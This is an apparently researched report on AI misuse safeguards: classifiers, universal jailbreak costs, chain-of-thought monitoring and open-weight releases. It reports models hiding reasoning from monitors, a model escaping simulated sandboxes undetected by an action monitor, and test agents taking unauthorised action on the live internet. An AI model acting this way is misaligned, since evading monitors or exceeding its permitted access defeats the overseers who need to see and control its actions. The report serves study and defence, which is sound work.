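*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system that starts from a written list of what to allow and what to block. The list is called a constitution, but it is separate from the document on Claude's values. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model with no safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers used a translated and reworded set of these, combined them with known jailbreaks, added harmless text from contractors, and fine-tuned two language models as classifiers on the result. One classifier reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, estimates after every token how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and cuts it off if the estimate gets too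 high.

Anthropic invited 405 people to search a prototype for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a subject, and offered up to $15,000 per report. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total. None found a method that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product.

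A later version, which covered chemical weapons, was much more practical. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds it hadn't been trained on, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The test used automated attacks, though, and people are often more inventive.

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice needs many correct answers in a row and can't tell which ones are wrong. They estimate that their most successful attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a project. At that rate, the chance of getting detailed answers at every step of a ten-step project is about 0.6%. This assumes one try per step, but an attacker who noticed a vague answer could ask again.

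Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that attackers had learned to disguise harmful exchanges so that neither the request nor the answer looked harmful by itself. These attacks also made the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. But the difference between those two results suggests that a better attack might reduce performance less.

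Anthropic built a classifier that reads the request and the answer together. To reduce the computation required, the researchers first screened traffic with a probe, a simple formula that looks for signs of harmful content in the model's internal activity. The model has to compute that activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier.

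| Design | Ordinary traffic refused | Cost, relative to the earlier design | Serious weaknesses per million attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate classifiers for request and answer | 0.073% | 100% | 19 |
| One classifier reading both | 0.038% | 150% | 9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 28% | 9 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 0.050% | 3.5% | 5 |

The clearest improvement is in the added cost of running a model, which fell from roughly 24% with the earlier design to less than 1% with the newest. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the newest design's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the improvement looks much smaller against the 0.073% listed in the table for the earlier design.

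The evidence on security is more limited. Testers found one serious weakness in the newest design in about 198,000 queries. At the earlier design's rate, they would have expected about four, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had eight serious weaknesses in 993,000 queries, less than half the earlier rate, which is better evidence that reading both sides of an exchange helps. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the newest design in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

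These results come from conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few people have a good reason to ask for detailed help with these weapons, so a classifier can be strict without annoying many users. Being strict about hacking is harder because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. An agent can also do harm through a long series of actions that each look ordinary, but Sharma and colleagues note that they tested only a chatbot with preset questions.

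### How long it takes to get past the safeguards

The UK's AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the time rose about 40-fold, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. Once the experts had a jailbreak, it worked on 98% of requests to the older model and 89% to the newer one.

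The 40-fold figure compares only two models, and a method that was already public worked on the older one. AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Protection also varied by subject within a single model, with a jailbreak taking five hours for biology and ten minutes for another subject. More capable models were barely harder to trick, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI concludes that protection depends mostly on how much work a company puts into it.

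Newer results are mixed. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is close to the 2025 figure for biology, which companies had previously defended better than hacking.

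As attackers automate their work, cost becomes a better measure than hours. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. That result is only provisional evidence of safety. Within weeks, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* described a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

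Fourteen thousand dollars would put off a curious teenager but not a criminal group or a government. Companies can also fix weaknesses they learn about, so an attacker may have to pay again. AISI argues that strong safeguards are worth having even if they eventually fail, because they can create an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it cheaply.

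### Reading the chain of thought

Because models now reason at length in text, developers can monitor that reasoning as well as actions and outputs. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a hard task it usually has to write down intermediate results and build on them. If a harmful plan is hard enough to require this, a monitor, often another language model, may find the plan in the text before the model acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

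*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that the ability to monitor models' reasoning might not last. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, its reasoning may become a less accurate record of how it reached its answer. Rewarding only the final answer can have a similar effect, because mostly the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. Even using a monitor to find and repair faulty training tasks carries some risk, because over many training runs developers might end up keeping the models whose cheating doesn't show in their reasoning.

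Chain-of-thought monitoring relies on models being unable to do much reasoning without writing it down, and on their having little control over what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented the lack of control as reassuring. By November, its researchers were more pessimistic in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). They found that base models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some changes to a model's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers call their measurements of both abilities imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more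 capable.

How well chain-of-thought monitoring works therefore does depend on where an ability comes from. It should work best on abilities that need long reasoning at the time of use. If a developer trains a new model on the results of an older model's search, as Ord describes, the new model may reach the same answers with much less written reasoning to check.

AISI's own reports moved in the same direction during 2026. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 experts, called the chain of thought the most informative signal available but said it was under significant pressure. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many properties that monitoring relies on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

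A Chinese news article on the December findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that, without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models that were told to leave something out, so the results don't show how often models do so in ordinary use.

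*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the same model, reports OpenAI's view that the decline comes with greater capability, not from design changes or training on the chain of thought. The commentary argues that if this is right, the method is unlikely to last another year without work to improve it.

Some researchers are trying to do that work. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's output. The measure is mutual information, which is how much reading the chain reduces one's uncertainty about the output:

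I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here C is the chain of thought, Y is the output, and H measures uncertainty. The method doesn't train the model against a monitor, so it doesn't directly reward the model for evading one. It improved monitoring in all three models whose chains of thought had become less informative, and it made unsafe answers easier to predict in models without that problem. But in principle, a chain of thought that only stated the answer in advance would also score well, without revealing why the model chose it.

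A monitor that reads only actions gives some protection, but it has become weaker too. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes under such a monitor. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped without setting off an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

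AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that experts disagree about whether monitoring a model's actions would be enough if developers could also block or undo suspicious ones. Probes might also help, and Anthropic's classifiers show that a simple probe can be useful while taking little compute. But detecting text about weapons is probably easier than detecting an intention to deceive, and *Loss of Oversight* says the more advanced methods of reading a model's internal activity are too immature to serve as a replacement.

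### Limits on tools, computation and users

Limiting a model's tools should help most when a harmful task depends on published facts. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a browser seemed to help the model in biology but rarely in hacking, which partly supports this. Hacking depends more on the connection to other computers than on the information on them.

In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's cyber tests took unauthorised action on the live internet. The agents had open internet access, and some safety filters were off, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI then paused its riskiest tests. By October it had restricted internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The incident is good evidence that open internet access is dangerous, but it doesn't show how much the new limits reduce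 the danger.

Developers can also cap how much computation each user gets. This would partly make up for the weakness of training-compute thresholds, which ignore computation at the time of use. In AISI's 2025 cyber tests, agents succeeded more often when they had more tokens. But a fixed cap becomes less effective as the software around a model improves. After two weeks of improving that software for one model, AISI needed about 13% of the tokens to reach the same 25% success rate. To hold attackers at that rate, a company would have had to cut its cap nearly eightfold, which would also affect everyone with a long but harmless task.

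Caps on suspicious requests slow down repeated attempts if a company can tell which accounts belong to the same person. With a limit of ten a day, an attacker who needs 139 attempts for a 50% chance of success would take two weeks with one account, but only a day with 14.

A company can offer a fuller model to users it has checked, such as vaccine researchers, and a more restricted one to everyone else. One reason to do this is that classifiers make mistakes. Suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of a company's ten million daily exchanges, or 5,000. If 100 of the ten million are real attempts to build a weapon and the classifier catches 95, then 98% of the flags are false alarms. These would fall mostly on people with legitimate work in chemistry and biology, since Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more for chemistry questions. Checking those people in advance would spare many of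 them from false alarms.

There is little public evidence on how well vetting keeps out people who would misuse a model. A vetted user's account could also be stolen, or the user could turn malicious later. AISI warns that looser kinds of access, such as permission to fine-tune a model or use it without some safeguards, may add weaknesses that are hard to fix. Vetted access therefore probably needs more monitoring than ordinary access, even though it is meant to refuse fewer requests.

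### When the weights are public

None of these limits constrains someone who runs a model on their own computers. In AISI's 2025 tests, a universal jailbreak took 20 minutes for an open-weight model and five hours for a well-defended closed one. After an attack, a company can fix its own service but not the copies other people have downloaded.

In July 2026, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3, shortly before the planned release of the model's weights. CAISI (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. The table compares Kimi K3's results with the US models most capable at cyber tasks. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web code, and the network attack has 32 steps.

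| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, with safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench flaws for which the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the US models. But the testers had turned off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public versions have them on. An attacker would therefore be choosing between a weaker model that helps straight away and a stronger one that takes time and money to trick. For someone without the skill to find a jailbreak, Kimi K3 might have been more useful. Its single completed attack shows that it could sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network by itself, but the test network had no active defenders and its designers had built in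 a route for the attack.

Supporters of open release point out that public weights let outside researchers examine a model directly, and much of the evidence on refusals, reward hacking and chains of thought comes from open-weight models. Defenders can use these models to find flaws in their own systems without sending private code to another company. Keeping weights secret may only delay misuse, since the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly. If attackers can already get similar help elsewhere, one more open model adds little risk.

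That last argument is strongest when open models are well behind closed ones. In December 2025 AISI used outside data to put the general gap at four to eight months, and said it had narrowed over the previous two years. According to CAISI, four publicly available closed models had completed the network attack before Kimi K3 did. The most advanced closed models are still ahead. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the hardest test network AISI had built. But an attacker only needs a model good enough for the target, even if better ones exist.

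The benefits of openness and the risk of misuse both depend on when a developer publishes a model's weights. A developer could first offer the model through its own service for several months, let defenders use it to repair their systems, and then publish the weights. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after releasing the model. The joint evaluation appeared on the seventh day, which left four days to act on it before the planned publication.
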